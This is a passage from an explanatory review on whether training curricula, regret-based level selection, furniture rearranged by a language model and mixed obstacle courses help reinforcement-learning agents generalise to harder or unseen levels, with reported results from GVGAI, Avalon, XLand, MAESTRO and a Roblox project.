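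The rule also held some agents back. In Boulderdash, they stopped winning at a difficulty of about 0.2, so the curriculum never gave them hard levels. Testing them on harder levels therefore became an unplanned test of extrapolation. Training on easy levels helped somewhat at difficulty 0.5, where the agents scored 11.78 compared with 6.29 for random play, but very little at difficulty 1, the hardest, where they scored 4.86 compared with 3.71.

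Agents extrapolated much better in Zelda. After 60 million training steps, agents trained only at difficulty 0.5 scored 4.00 at difficulty 1, while agents trained at difficulty 1 scored 3.56. Raising the difficulty in Zelda adds enemies and complicates the maze but doesn't change what the player has to do. However, the agents trained at difficulty 1 did strangely badly on easier levels after 60 million steps and improved a lot with further training, so 3.56 may be an unusually low score to compare against.

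Training on progressively harder levels did not make up for a generator that left out important kinds of level. Agents trained this way on Frogs won 57% of the generator's hardest levels but none of their attempts at five human-designed levels that Justesen and colleagues considered about as hard.

The clearest 3D evidence that easy levels help comes from comparing agents trained with and without the curriculum in Avalon. When Albrecht and colleagues trained IMPALA for 50 million steps, its average human-normalised score over all 20 tasks was 0.203 with the curriculum and 0.000 without it. Even on "eat", the easiest task, the scores were 0.716 and 0.001.

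This shows that the agents needed the curriculum to learn anything in that number of steps, but not that a curriculum improves generalisation among agents that have learned equally well. To test that, an experimenter would have to compare agents with the same training score, or give the agent without a curriculum some other help, such as human demonstrations.

### Choosing levels by regret

A rule that raises the difficulty setting works only if the setting matches what the agent finds hard. Regret-based selection doesn't need a difficulty setting. As mentioned in the previous section, regret is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's own:

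$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = V_\theta(\pi^*) - V_\theta(\pi)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi^*$ is the best policy for that level, and $V_\theta$ is the expected return on that level. Regret is low on levels the agent has mastered and on impossible levels, because no policy could do better on them. Levels with high regret are therefore hard for the agent but solvable.

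Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis, describes a version that keeps a store of useful levels:

1. The program sometimes generates a new level at random. The agent plays it without learning from it, and the program estimates the regret.
2. If the estimate is among the highest so far, the level goes into the store.
3. The rest of the time, the agent trains on a level from the store, usually one with high regret. The program then updates the estimate.
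4. As the agent masters a level, its regret falls and other levels take its place.

Since the best possible return is usually unknown, the program often substitutes the agent's highest return on the level so far, as in the maze experiments of the previous section. The following invented example shows the consequences for an agent that can jump but has never used a log:

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's best so far | Agent's average | True regret | Estimated regret |
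|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow chasm | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wide chasm | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chasm too wide for any player | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap that needs a log | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The estimate correctly ranks the wide chasm above the narrow one, but it treats the gap that needs a log as impossible. The agent will rarely train on levels like this unless it gets across by luck. Regret-based selection with this estimate is therefore better at moving an agent on to harder levels than at introducing it to a new mechanism.

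Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that current estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels. They report better results with a new estimate, especially in large environments when they combined it with a new way of generating levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) picks levels that the agent solves only some of the time, instead of using regret. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, a simple score for this is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. But a level the agent has never solved still scores 0, so this doesn't help with the log either.

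### Does regret-based selection work on levels designed by people?

Samvelyan extended the method to games with two players, in which the difficulty of a level also depends on the opponent. A small example in the thesis shows why the program should choose the level and the opponent together. Against three opponents, the agent's regret on one level is 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, while on another it is 0.4 against all three. A program that chose levels by their average regret would pick the second level and miss the pairing with a regret of 0.6. The same could happen with terrain and mechanisms in a 3D world. An agent might handle narrow ledges and sliding doors separately, but fail when a door slides open onto a ledge.

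Samvelyan's method, MAESTRO, trained agents on generated levels of two games. In LaserTag, two agents hunt each other in a grid maze, and in the other, two cars race on a track seen from above. The test levels were 13 LaserTag mazes designed by people and 21 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. In both games, MAESTRO's agents did better overall than agents from six other training methods. On the four mazes and three tracks where Samvelyan made the comparison, they also beat agents trained for just as long on only that level.

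These results don't isolate the choice of levels, because MAESTRO also gave its agents different opponents. A specialist may have known the maze better but lost because it was used to its training opponents. The racing game provides a more relevant comparison, with agents trained on high-regret tracks beating those trained on random ones. The test circuits had unfamiliar layouts and different proportions from the generated tracks, but the cars behaved as they had in training.

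Another experiment in the thesis comes closer to testing difficulty. In a 2D dungeon game, a program trained to produce high regret placed up to four obstacles, such as lava or a locked door, in a five-by-five-square room. As training went on, the agent improved at larger levels that combined locked doors, monsters and lava, although it never trained on levels of that size. The experiment had no agent trained on randomly placed obstacles for comparison, so the improvement might not depend on regret.

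The strongest 3D evidence comes from XLand, where a curriculum that selected tasks by regret gave AdA an advantage over agents trained on random tasks. AdA also did better than an agent whose curriculum used a simpler filter, particularly when the agents had several trials to work out the rules. Each result came from a single training run, but the researchers had found little variation between runs.

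### Rearranging the furniture after a failure

Regret-based selection can only choose among levels that the generator produces. Yeo and colleagues instead propose changing a level in response to the agent's mistakes. In their system, a navigation agent looks for an object, such as a fridge, in a simulated home. A language model examines an overhead picture of the agent's path, identifies problems such as passing too close to furniture, and suggests a kind of change that would give the agent practice. The model then moves or turns one object at a time, for example to make a passage narrower. A separate program stops each object before it collides with another.

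The system can respond to problems even in successful attempts, which a rule based on wins and losses would miss. But it aims to make the level as hard as possible while keeping it solvable, so it needs a reliable check that the agent can still get through. Without one, it could lower the agent's score by moving a sofa in front of the only door. The language model sometimes misjudges the effect of its changes, and Yeo and colleagues tried showing it the new layout so that it could correct them.

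The researchers produced altered homes as a proof of concept but did not train an agent in them, so it is not known whether the method improves generalisation or would work better than moving furniture at random.

### Practising the transitions

A varied training set may still lack the combinations an agent will meet in a test. A recent student project at Stanford studied this problem using obstacle courses in the 3D game platform Roblox, where a character jumps between platforms. The agent received 24 numbers, including the relative positions of the nearest platforms, instead of images. It first learned from about 10,000 human actions and then trained with PPO.

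An agent trained on one course succeeded in 79% of its attempted jumps to the next platform on that course. On each of twelve new courses, it succeeded in between 0% and 50% of its attempts and could not get past the first gap or so. It had memorised a compass direction and walked off the side of courses that ran another way, even though its inputs correctly indicated where the next platform was.

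The students then trained an agent on those twelve courses, each built from one kind of section, such as a staircase or a zigzag. Its average success rate on them was about 85%. For the final agent, they continued this training with six more courses, which a generator had made by joining different kinds of section. They tested both agents on three other mixed courses, which neither had seen:

| Held-out course | Trained on 12 unmixed courses | After adding 6 mixed courses | Furthest platform reached after adding them |
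|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 1 | 3% | 67% | 3 of 11 |
| Mix 2 | 0% | 100% | 11 of 11 |
| Mix 3 | 52% | 86% | 7 of 13 |

The success rates make the agent look better than it was. On Mix 1, it never got beyond the third platform. Its 67% success rate there matches two successful jumps followed by one failure, so practically every attempt must have ended at the same gap. Six successes and one failure give the 86% on Mix 3. The agent always chose the action it rated highest, so repeated attempts went much the same way, and the dozens of attempts on each course provide little more evidence than one.

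The agent averaged 52% on six further held-out courses. It finished none of them and failed at the first jump on two. The students also repeated the last stage of training three times, with fewer steps. The average success rates on the original three held-out courses were 46%, 95% and 86%, but none of the three agents finished Mix 2.

Even so, all three repeats did better than the earlier agent on Mix 1, with success rates of 87% to 97%. The earlier agent probably did worse because it had practised each kind of section but not the change from one to the next. The experiment doesn't fully isolate this cause, because the final agent had also trained for longer and on more courses. Comparing it with an agent that had the same amount of training and six additional unmixed courses would control for both differences. A hand-written rule also made the agents jump whenever they were about to walk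 off an edge, so they didn't have to learn all of the timing.

### Harder levels, new mechanisms or only new seeds?

Training on more levels has the best-established benefit, but the Procgen and robot-arm experiments show it only for new seeds, including new objects and backgrounds. More levels might not help an agent cross a wide chasm if the generator never makes one.

Curricula that raise difficulty during training have been shown to make hard levels learnable, but not to prepare agents for levels beyond the training range. In Frogs and Zelda, agents trained this way reached difficulty 1 during training, so the hardest test levels were no harder than those they had practised. The clearest improvement at held-out settings came from adding episodic memory to the network in DeepMind's memory tasks.

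The Roblox project offers some evidence, from very few courses, that practice with mixed courses helps agents with new combinations. For new rules, the only controlled evidence among these experiments comes from XLand, where a larger pool of tasks, regret-based selection and larger networks each improved AdA's scores. Those new rules were built from familiar parts. None of the experiments shows that a change in training helps an agent with a kind of mechanism its generator could not produce.
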